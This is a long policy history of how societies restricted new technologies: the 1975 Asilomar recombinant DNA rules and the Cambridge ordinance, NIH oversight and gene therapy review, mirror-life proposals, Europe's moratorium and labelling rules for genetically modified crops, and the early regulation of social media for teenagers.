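About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed adequate containment, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The organisers' published statement, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), sorted the work into four levels:

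| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Minimal** | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| **Low** | DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, restricted access |
| **Moderate** | DNA from mammals and birds, which might contain hidden viruses | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria |
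| **High** | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more drugs | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste |

The scientists wanted to defer a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They admitted that their first estimates of risk would be largely intuitive, so they recommended starting with strict precautions and changing them as knowledge improved.

Their most original idea was to use bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed a strain of *E. coli* that needed a chemical supplied in the laboratory to build its cell wall. NIH's standard for such weakened hosts, called EK2, allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside. A dense culture contains roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a spilt litre could leave about 10,000 survivors. Laboratories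 therefore also needed physical barriers.

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. It released them on 23 June 1976, the same day the Cambridge city council held its first hearing on the subject.

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and some of its biologists objected. A local weekly put the dispute on its cover with the headline "Biohazards at Harvard". The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. At one of them, recorded in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet".

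Robert Neer, a resident who later worked on the city's rules, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of danger. Councillors also heard Nobel laureates disagree about whether the work was safe. In July, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It later extended the moratorium by another three months.

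The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of members in a letter of August 1976 (City of Cambridge, 1976). He expected a board of supporters and opponents to split into camps that competed for the neutral members, and he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable scientists who had not already taken sides. He therefore appointed residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases.

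The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had "exercised sober judgement".

On 7 February 1977 Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules, though he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that another councillor, Barbara Ackerman, said scientists barred from their laboratories would work in their basements in the next town.

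### What the residents added

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines law for all recombinant DNA research in the city, regardless of who funded it. It required EK2 bacteria in all P3 experiments and banned anything more hazardous. Laboratories had to train their staff, investigate unusual illnesses and try to check whether the bacteria were surviving in workers' intestines. A new city committee could inspect laboratories, and the health commissioner could close them. If NIH relaxed its containment rules for an experiment, the committee still had to approve the change.

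The residents devised few of these safeguards themselves. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, said it had taken the extra precautions from other groups' reports. The board mainly helped by getting them into law and making the decision acceptable to people who distrusted Harvard. The ordinance also required laboratories' internal safety committees to include a technician and someone from outside the institution, who were probably less likely than the professors to approve a colleague's experiment as a favour.

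In 1981 the council extended the rules to companies that made products with recombinant DNA and required them to share the cost of enforcement. Vellucci cast the only vote against, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The biotechnology company Biogen still moved to the city, and 130 companies now hold permits there.

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, conclude that the country's most restrictive ordinance helped anchor the industry in the city. The historian Robin Scheffler similarly argues in MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* that predictable rules reassured lenders and property developers. This is plausible, but companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and probably would have accepted a good deal of regulation to be there.

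Public fear in the city has since faded. *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), a presentation from the Cambridge Public Health Department, says that recent disputes over laboratory buildings there have been about nuisances and housing. City officials credit their open procedures for this, though decades without a serious accident must have helped too.

### Why voluntary rules held

Besides Cambridge, eight cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research, so universities faced the prospect of different rules in every town, much as boiler makers had before 1915. *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) records twelve days of hearings that a subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology held between March and September. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a national commission that would have regulated the research,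 including in private laboratories.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none became law. But while Congress was considering them, every laboratory had a strong reason to follow the NIH guidelines, because a scandal would have helped Kennedy. The threat of legislation probably did more to make laboratories comply in those years than NIH's own penalties did.

Under the review system, the national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised NIH on the rules and publicly reviewed the most novel or hazardous experiments. A biosafety committee at each institution approved most of the rest. In 1978 the government added more people from outside science to the national committee, including critics of the research. One of them, Sheldon Krimsky, had served on the Cambridge review board.

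NIH enforced the guidelines through its research funding. An institution that accepted any NIH grant for recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all such work, including privately funded projects. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and he lost NIH grants as a result. NIH could not penalize a company this way if it received no NIH money. Many companies complied voluntarily, but outside places like Cambridge they could generally choose not to.

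Like the Atomic Energy Commission, NIH had a conflict between promoting and regulating, since it funded the research it policed. Kennedy's commission would have separated the two jobs, as Congress had just done for nuclear power. There was less pressure to do this for gene splicing because there had been no accident or long record of concealment.

### How the rules loosened

At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears by feeding mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. None of those mice became infected. Biologists were also learning that bacteria exchange genes in nature more often than they had thought.

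NIH first relaxed its rules substantially in December 1978. After further changes, most experiments needed little more than ordinary good laboratory practice by the early 1980s. The 1978 changes came a few months before the mouse results were published, so they depended heavily on the judgement of experts, many of whom wanted to get on with the work. Their judgement has held up well. Cambridge Day reports that no known public health crisis anywhere has been linked to recombinant DNA research.

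This makes it hard to say how much the rules improved safety. If most of the experiments were harmless, strict containment prevented few infections from them. But the rules probably protected laboratory workers from ordinary germs, since a ban on sucking up liquids by mouth works against unaltered bacteria too.

The institutions lasted much longer than the fear. The Cambridge committee was still overseeing gene-editing experiments in 2015, and NIH (2024) extended its guidelines to organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows.

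### Jesse Gelsinger and the end of public case review

From the 1980s the national committee also reviewed gene therapy, in which doctors put DNA into patients to treat disease. It debated each proposed trial in public. In 1997 NIH took away the committee's power to approve trials, leaving that decision to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews applications in private. The committee could still discuss unusual trials, but it could only give advice.

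Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. On 13 September 1999 doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and four days later he died of a massive immune reaction. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form also did not mention that monkeys given a similar virus had died.

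NIH then asked other researchers using the same type of virus about their results. They told it about 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported on time. Almost everyone in the field had been ignoring a reporting duty that came with their grants, and NIH had not noticed, so this part of the guidelines had become symbolic.

After Gelsinger's death, the FDA stopped the university's gene therapy trials, and both the FDA and NIH tightened monitoring. The national committee did not get its veto back. In 2014, following advice from the Institute of Medicine, NIH limited the committee's reviews to exceptional trials. In 2019 it ended the reviews, renamed the committee and asked it to advise on emerging technologies instead.

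Local committees still have to approve these trials, so patients kept some of the protection the system had offered. The FDA also has much stronger legal powers than the committee had, and they apply to private companies. But it usually keeps applications confidential, whereas the committee's public debates gave outsiders a chance to object before a trial began.

### Precaution, or a way to keep outsiders out?

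Many scientists regard Asilomar as a model of how to handle a new technology because researchers paused before anyone was hurt, started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, a fellow organiser, signed a similar appeal for caution over the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Gizmodo Australia quotes the appeal's conclusion that public trust requires "ongoing transparency and open discussion".

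Critics reply that the scientists defined the problem so that they could solve it themselves. Russo's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the participants "an elite group". The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda and concentrated on accidents, which better laboratories and weaker bacteria could prevent. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA in its early years, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse. The omission was serious because the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to develop weapons through genetic engineering.

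The critics are right about the agenda, but public participation did not change it much. Sullivan had asked the Cambridge board to consider accidents and public health, and it stayed within those limits. The accident record supports the scientists' approach fairly well, though they had not planned to submit to a city council. Scheffler says in OODA Loop's *Beneath the biotech boom* that Asilomar "did not settle the question of the safety of genetic engineering". Its principles were for academic research, so Cambridge had to work out how to apply them to industry. Laboratory rules also did not resolve the objections to releasing altered organisms, and those objections later dominated the European dispute over genetically modified food.

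About 300 people, including ethicists and social scientists, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the agenda included biological weapons, as well as a hazard that nobody had discussed in 1975.

### Mirror-image organisms

Many of life's molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and living things almost always use the same one. Their proteins, for example, are built from left-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail too.

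Mirror life does not exist yet, but scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026). In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror organisms could be catastrophic for people and ecosystems, and called for a moratorium on creating them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of the 38 had worked towards mirror life, and that they did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria.

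That makes this pause easier to keep than the 1974 pause, because few researchers have to give anything up. But it has no end date, and mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines, so scientists still have to decide which research comes too close to creating a living organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that voluntary promises by scientists and funders could prepare the way for government rules. There have been no protests like those in Cambridge to push governments to act faster.

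The United States Government (2026) took a first step on 20 July, when it banned federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to this category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Stopping privately funded work would require new legislation, according to another footnote, so the gap that Kennedy tried to close in 1977 remains. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said that the policy's broad categories could also block research needed to fight outbreaks.

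NIH is replacing its 1976 guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that covers natural germs and toxins as well as altered organisms. This closes a gap, since a dangerous virus can escape from a laboratory whether or not anyone has spliced its genes. Institutions would have to publish reports of all but the most minor incidents, and every local committee would need at least two members from outside the institution. A single committee member could approve low-risk experiments. The main penalty would still be the loss of NIH funding, so compliance would be voluntary for institutions that receive none.

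NIH planned to publish the final version of its new rules in autumn 2026. Cambridge has some protection if they turn out to be weaker. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), an updated version of the 1977 ordinance, keeps the old guidelines in force in the city if NIH abolishes them. If the new policy counts as an amendment instead, the city's health commissioner has sixty days to act before it takes effect there automatically.

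## Genetically modified crops in Europe: a halt, new approval rules and labels

By the end of the 1990s, American farmers were growing more than half of their soybeans and about a third of their maize and cotton from genetically modified seed. European farmers planted hardly any, and their governments had stopped approving new varieties.

The crops were made with the gene-splicing methods that biologists had debated at Asilomar, and most had one of two new traits. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so farmers can spray a whole field without harming the crop. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that lets them make a protein that kills certain caterpillars.

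### Why Americans accepted the crops

In 1986 the US government decided that existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology. Its agencies judged a new food by what was in it, not by how breeders had made it (Lynch and Vogel 2001, *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*). In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that the Flavr Savr, a modified tomato, was as safe as other tomatoes. After that, modified foods needed no label and did not automatically need a full scientific review. The Department of Agriculture both regulated and promoted the crops, a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

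In a January 1999 poll, 81 percent of Americans wanted compulsory labels on modified food, and that August only a third knew that supermarkets sold it. In May 1999 researchers reported that Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars in the laboratory. Congress and the regulators held hearings, and McDonald's and a few other companies said they would stop buying modified crops, but no wide backlash followed.

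Americans also trusted their officials more. Lynch and Vogel report that 90 percent believed what the Department of Agriculture said about biotechnology, while only 12 percent of Europeans trusted their national regulators.

### Mad cow disease and unlabelled soybeans

For years the British government had insisted that mad cow disease (BSE) was no danger to people, and the European Commission had accepted its assurances. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had developed a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE.

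The first genetically modified soybeans from the United States reached Europe late that year. They made up only about 2 percent of the American harvest, but they arrived mixed with ordinary beans, and Monsanto, the American company that developed the seed, chose not to label them. European regulators had approved the beans, but shoppers could hardly avoid them because more than half of processed foods contained soy. The new trait mainly saved farmers money. Unilever's German division cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes because nobody could guarantee that the beans were unmodified.

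Many Europeans had doubts about genetic engineering before the British announcement about BSE. In a 1995 survey, 85 percent of Swedes and 57 percent of Germans called the technology a serious health hazard, compared with 21 percent of Americans. In a similar survey from the late 1990s, the Swedish and German figures were lower, at 65 and 50 percent, and the British figure was 39 percent both times. Lynch and Vogel therefore go too far when they write that it is "impossible to exaggerate" what the BSE failure did to European attitudes. Strong opposition did grow in Britain, from 29 percent in 1996 to 40 percent in 1998. BSE probably intensified existing doubts, and it gave campaigners a convincing answer to any official who said the food was safe.

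### Supermarkets and ministers

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against genetically modified crops across Europe, and British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods". Monsanto responded with advertisements in Britain and France in 1998. While the advertisements ran, the share of British consumers with a negative view of genetically modified food rose from 44 to 51 percent.

Iceland, a British frozen-food chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would produce foods without modified soy. Sainsbury's and other supermarkets then removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products. Bernauer and Meins (2003) argue in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* that these campaigns split the European industry, while American farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers stayed united. Supermarkets could protect their reputations by changing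 suppliers, an option seed companies didn't have because modified seed was the product they sold.

European law also gave opponents many opportunities to block modified crops. Under a 1990 directive, every member state could object to a new crop, and any of them could provisionally ban an approved one if it had reason to think the crop was dangerous. France had been one of the technology's strongest supporters, but after the Greens joined a new government in 1997, their environment minister, Dominique Voynet, refused to sign the consent for two products that had already passed the European process. Opponents of modified crops had allies who kept to the cause in office, unlike the French anti-nuclear movement, which had failed partly because its Socialist allies dropped the cause once in government.

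The European Union approved its last genetically modified crop under the old rules in 1998. In June 1999 five governments said they would block further approvals. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe this de facto moratorium as a political decision to wait until member states had agreed on a more rigorous system.

Harrison, who has taken part in protests about AI, estimates that protest, including public advocacy as well as demonstrations, raised the probability of the moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points. He studied this case in more depth than the German nuclear phase-out, but the range is still his own judgement of what would have happened otherwise, not the result of a calculation. Even if the protests made a moratorium certain, his figures imply a 50 to 70 percent chance of one without them. That may be too high, because both the supermarkets' withdrawal and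 the French reversal depended heavily on organised opponents.

### The trade dispute

Lynch and Vogel found little evidence for American officials' suspicion that Europe's restrictions were protectionist. Europe grew few soybeans, so limits on imports mostly raised the cost of feed for European farmers. The main French farmers' union had supported modified maize, and European seed companies lost sales along with Monsanto.

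The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. The European side denied that any moratorium existed. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a case summary from the US trade representative's office, a panel ruled in 2006 that one had been in force between June 1999 and August 2003. The panel found undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute, and found that the national bans were not based on proper risk assessments.

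The end date is when the World Trade Organization set up the panel. Agence Europe's *Previous European moratorium on GMOs* (2006) gives the dates as 1998 to 2004, which fits the approvals better, since the next approval, for a type of sweetcorn, came in May 2004.

The ruling is weak evidence for or against the safety of the products. The panel said it did not examine whether they were safe, according to a news report that the campaign group GMWatch reposted as *WTO's decision on GM foods in Europe did not cover safety issues*.

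### What replaced the moratorium

| Measure | What it does | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Directive 2001/18** | Requires assessment of long-term environmental effects, monitoring after approval, and renewal after at most ten years | Modified crops |
| **General Food Law, 2002** | Created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | Food scandals |
| **Regulation 1829/2003** | Sets approval and labelling rules for modified food and animal feed | Modified crops |
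| **Regulation 1830/2003** | Makes each business pass on written records of modified ingredients and keep them for five years | Modified crops |
| **Directive 2015/412** | Lets a country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety | Modified crops |

A 1998 rule required labels only where tests could find modified DNA or protein in the food. Refining removes both from soybean oil, so a test could not show whether the oil came from modified soybeans. The 2003 rules cover such oil too, so they require a paper trail from the farm to the shop.

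European labelling rules exempt accidental traces of an approved genetically modified crop, up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient. In a biscuit made with soy flour, the limit applies to the flour, not the whole biscuit. A baker who deliberately uses modified flour must label the biscuits, no matter how little of it they contain.

EFSA traces its origin to "a series of food crises". Besides BSE, these included dioxin in Belgian food in 1999, a scandal that brought down Belgium's government. So the authority would almost certainly have been created even without the backlash against modified crops. It assesses the risks of each crop but can only advise. National governments vote on the approval, and when they fail to reach the required majority for or against, as they usually do, the Commission decides.

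The 2015 directive gets around this deadlock by letting a country ban a crop on grounds such as land use or farm policy, without arguing that it is dangerous. Seventeen countries, and regions of two others, soon did so. Harrison reports that Europe grows only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, and has 0.05 percent of the world's total.

### What the safety reviews found

In 2000 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the safety of the modified foods then on sale but recommended considering studies of long-term consumption. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a National Academies report that drew on more than 900 publications, found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

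The committee also compared disease trends in North America, where people had been eating these foods since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no pattern suggesting that the crops contributed to cancer, obesity, diabetes, autism or food allergies. Differences in diet and medical records between countries could hide a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown up after twenty years. The European Commission's 2010 summary of 130 research projects likewise concluded that modified crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones.

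The environmental evidence is more mixed. Later field studies found that Bt pollen posed a negligible risk to monarch butterflies, and the 2016 committee found that Bt crops had generally reduced insecticide use. But farmers growing herbicide-tolerant crops relied so heavily on glyphosate that weeds evolved resistance to it, which the committee called a major agricultural problem.

In a 2016 study of American farms, Perry and colleagues found that growers of glyphosate-tolerant soybeans used 28 percent more herbicide by weight than growers of other soybeans, while growers of tolerant maize used about 1 percent less than growers of other maize. Weight is a crude measure because a kilogram of glyphosate is less toxic than a kilogram of some of the weedkillers it replaced.

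British trials published in 2003 tested the effect on wildlife by sowing half of each field with a genetically modified, herbicide-tolerant crop and the other half with a conventional one. In beet and spring oilseed rape fields, the modified half had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and so less food for insects and birds. Maize fields showed the opposite result. The harm came from killing weeds too thoroughly, and a farmer could cause the same harm with a conventional crop and a more effective weedkiller.

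### Protection, choice and lost crops

Compulsory review can catch an unsafe product before anyone eats it. In the 1990s an American seed company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans, then dropped them when tests showed that they could trigger nut allergies. European approval rules would have required those tests. In 2000 a maize called StarLink, which American regulators had approved only for animals because of doubts about allergies, was found in taco shells. Tests on people who reported reactions found no sign that they were allergic to it, but the companies still had to recall hundreds of products. European tracing would have made it easier to find where StarLink had entered the food supply.

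Even so, the rules probably prevented little illness, because the approved crops seem to have caused little or none elsewhere. Europe also kept importing modified soybeans and maize for its livestock. It more plausibly reduced a hazard by avoiding the heavy dependence on one weedkiller, glyphosate, that came with the American crops. But European farmers still spray glyphosate, and limits on spraying would have addressed this problem more directly than rules about breeding.

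The rules are easier to justify as a way to give people a choice. People may want to avoid a food because of religion, environmental concerns or dislike of the company that sells it, and they don't need to prove that it is dangerous. In practice, shoppers got little choice. Lynch and Vogel noted in 2001 that hardly any food carried the new label because supermarkets stocked hardly any that needed it. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on modified feed need no label, so the law leaves shoppers uninformed about the main way modified crops enter the European food supply.

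Many opponents cared most about corporate control. Monsanto had bought many seed companies, and farmers heard rumours that it would introduce a "terminator gene" to make saved seed sterile. Keeping the crops out limited Monsanto's hold on European farming. But according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026), developing a crop under the EU's approval rules often costs several tens of millions of euros. Only large multinationals can easily pay that, so the rules protected them from smaller competitors, including public institutes that might have given seed away.

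This expense also supports the argument that the rules kept useful crops out. Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world in 2014 and found that modified crops reduced pesticide use by 37 percent and raised yields by 22 percent on average. The gains were larger in developing countries, so Europe probably gave up less than these averages suggest. The 2016 American committee found no sign that the crops had made national yields grow faster than before.

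The backlash may have done its greatest harm outside Europe. In 2002, during a food shortage, Zambia refused genetically modified American maize as food aid. Its government said it feared for people's health, and it also worried that European buyers would reject Zambian crops if the maize spread to local fields.

### The American label

A Vermont law that took effect in July 2016 required food companies to state plainly on the package that a food was "produced with genetic engineering". Later that month, Congress overrode it with a national law that food manufacturers much preferred.

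The Department of Agriculture's rule under that law became compulsory in 2022. It replaced the familiar terms with "bioengineered" and let companies put the information behind a QR code. It exempted refined sugar and oil if tests could not detect modified DNA in them, although these are among the most common products of modified crops. It allowed up to 5 percent accidental modified material in an ingredient, over five times the European limit. If a company breaks the rule, the department can investigate and publish its findings, but it cannot fine the company or order a recall.

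This is a small but clear case of symbolic restriction. The label could do little to reduce hazards, since the foods were already on sale and regulators considered them safe, and it gave people little of the information they had asked for. Federal courts have since faulted both the QR code option and the exclusion of refined foods. Industry support for the national law was also a warning sign, because many of the same companies had fought hard against state labels.

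### Gene editing and the law of 2026

Newer methods can edit a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without leaving in a gene from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the existing rules. The ruling was hard to enforce, because inspectors would often have no way to prove that imported grain had been edited. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that 92 percent of recorded edits are small changes of a type that standard tests generally can't tell apart from natural mutations.

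The EU adopted a separate law for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, which still has to write the detailed procedures, the law entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, the old rules cover these plants.

The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes two categories of these plants. Category 1 is for plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from the approval system for modified crops. Seed bags must carry a label and a public database will list the varieties, but food made from them needs no label. Category 2 is for plants with larger changes, which still need a risk assessment, approval, tracing and labels. Countries can still ban their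 cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

Europe has moved towards the American practice of judging a plant by its traits. At Parliament's request, however, plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1. Excluding herbicide-tolerant plants is sensible because herbicide tolerance has the worst environmental record of any trait, although breeders can produce tolerant crops by conventional methods without facing the same rules. The case for excluding insect-resistant plants is much weaker on the evidence.

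Opponents object mainly to the loss of case-by-case assessment and consumer labels. Hungarian environmental groups cite an analysis suggesting that 94 percent of the plants the law covers could qualify for category 1, as Ancsy (2026) reports on the news site Hír.ma. ARGE Gentechnik-frei (2026), which represents Austrian producers of food without modified ingredients, says such businesses now face serious obstacles. They will still have to keep edited plants out of their products, but they will no longer have the tracing system that helps them do it.

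In September the Slovak government and a group led by Dottenfelder Bio-Saat, a German organic plant breeder, challenged the law in the EU's courts. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the Slovak government acted after an appeal from more than 300 organisations, experts and public figures. Prime Minister Robert Fico gave health as his reason and said the law was "just about business", according to Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026). The safety reviews give little support to his health argument, though they mostly covered older crops. The complaint about choice is harder to answer, since shoppers will lose information that current rules entitle them to.

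England left the EU's system after Brexit and loosened its rules before the EU did. In November, GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid* reported that a court had found England's regulations on edited plants unlawful because of how ministers made them. Within weeks, the government decided to keep its policy of not requiring labels or tracing. Neither England nor the EU has loosened its rules in this way for the older modified crops. GMWatch's *Review 606* acknowledges that the industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions that followed the revolt of the 1990s.

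## Social media: age limits, duties of care and lawsuits

Europeans turned against genetically modified crops before their farmers had planted many, but the backlash against social media began when about two billion people were already using Facebook. Governments therefore could not simply withhold approval. They have instead set minimum ages, required companies to assess and reduce risks, and sued them.

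### From a data scandal to a parents' campaign

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that also collected information about their friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. But the scandal was about privacy, and few users could name any harm they had suffered.

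The European Union's new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect two months later. It set a stricter standard for consent, and websites responded with notices asking visitors to accept tracking. In 2020 Midas Nouwens and colleagues studied notices from five large suppliers on popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met basic legal requirements. In an experiment, moving the opt-out button to a later screen raised the consent rate by more than 20 percentage points. If a button's position affects people's choices that much, the notices don't protect them much. Consent notices are therefore a fairly clear symbolic restriction, but the law behind them has real force. In 2023 Ireland's regulator used it to fine Facebook's owner €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

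Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, turned attention to children in 2021 when she gave the *Wall Street Journal* and American regulators thousands of pages of internal documents and then testified to the Senate. The company's researchers had found that 32 percent of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. One of their slides overstated this as one in three of all teenage girls. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both sides relied on what girls believed the app did to them, which is weak evidence of its actual effect. But the documents showed that the company, which renamed itself Meta that October, had studied possible harm to children and kept the results to itself.

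Bereaved parents kept the issue in public view. In 2022 a London coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell from an act of self-harm, and her father Ian became a leading campaigner for regulation. In 2024 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which proposed that children stay off social media until 16. Campaigners now had leaders and a demand that legislators could write into a bill, both of which Wilson thought diffuse anger needed.

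### Does social media harm adolescents?

Adolescent mental health got worse in many countries during the 2010s. Data in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta, show that major depressive episodes among young people in the state more than doubled between 2013–14 and 2022–23. The judge found that problematic social media use was one cause and acknowledged others, such as abuse, violence and poor neighbourhoods. Depressive episodes rose fairly steadily from 2009, with a sharper increase around the pandemic. Instagram launched in October 2010, so it can't have started the trend, though it may have helped sustain it.

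Researchers disagree about how strongly social media use and poor mental health go together. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. There are thousands of defensible ways to measure technology use and wellbeing, so they compared the results across many of them. They found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.)

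Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge, who testified in the New Mexico case, object that this figure combines social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. Haidt puts the correlation for girls' use of social media alone at about 0.15 to 0.2.

A correlation of 0.2 between social media use and depression implies a much larger difference in risk than a correlation of 0.06. If 10 percent of girls are depressed and we compare the heavier-using half of girls with the lighter-using half, then by a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.06 means that about 11 percent of the heavier users and 9 percent of the lighter users are depressed. With a correlation of 0.2, the figures are about 13.5 and 6.5 percent, so the heavier users are about twice as likely to be depressed.

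Neither correlation shows what causes what, because unhappy teenagers may simply spend more time online. To test for causation, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Their wellbeing rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations, or 9% of the typical distance between a person and the average. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments of various kinds and found a similar average effect that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that people who stop for only a few days may experience something like withdrawal, and that longer breaks showed benefits.

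Haidt also argues that such experiments miss most of the harm, because a girl who quits Instagram by herself is cut off from friends who still use it, whereas if they all quit, they might go back to meeting in person. Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2022) could study whole groups because Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. After it arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations compared with students at colleges that didn't have it yet, about a fifth of the estimated effect of losing a job. The study is good evidence of harm, but the students were older than the children in today's debate, and the Facebook they used lacked most of the features that now worry parents.

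Another experiment suggests that many users feel trapped. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it. They would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, give it up. If teenagers feel the same way, a rule that applied to everyone could help them in a way individual parents can't.

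In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Later studies have not overturned this. Some harm is likely, but it is probably small on average and much larger for a minority of users. According to an internal Meta presentation from 2022, 18.3 percent of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with "problematic use", which is not a medical diagnosis.

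### Australia's age limit

Governments have acted without waiting for researchers to agree. Their main responses differ in what they require and in who checks:

| | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Australia's age limit** | Take reasonable steps to stop under-16s having accounts | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million |
| **Britain's Online Safety Act** | Assess and reduce risks from illegal content and risks to children | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
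| **EU's Digital Services Act** | Assess and reduce risks every year (largest platforms) | European Commission and outside auditors | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| **Meta's settlement with US states** | Build specified limits into Facebook and Instagram for under-18s | Auditor who reports to the states | Set by a court |

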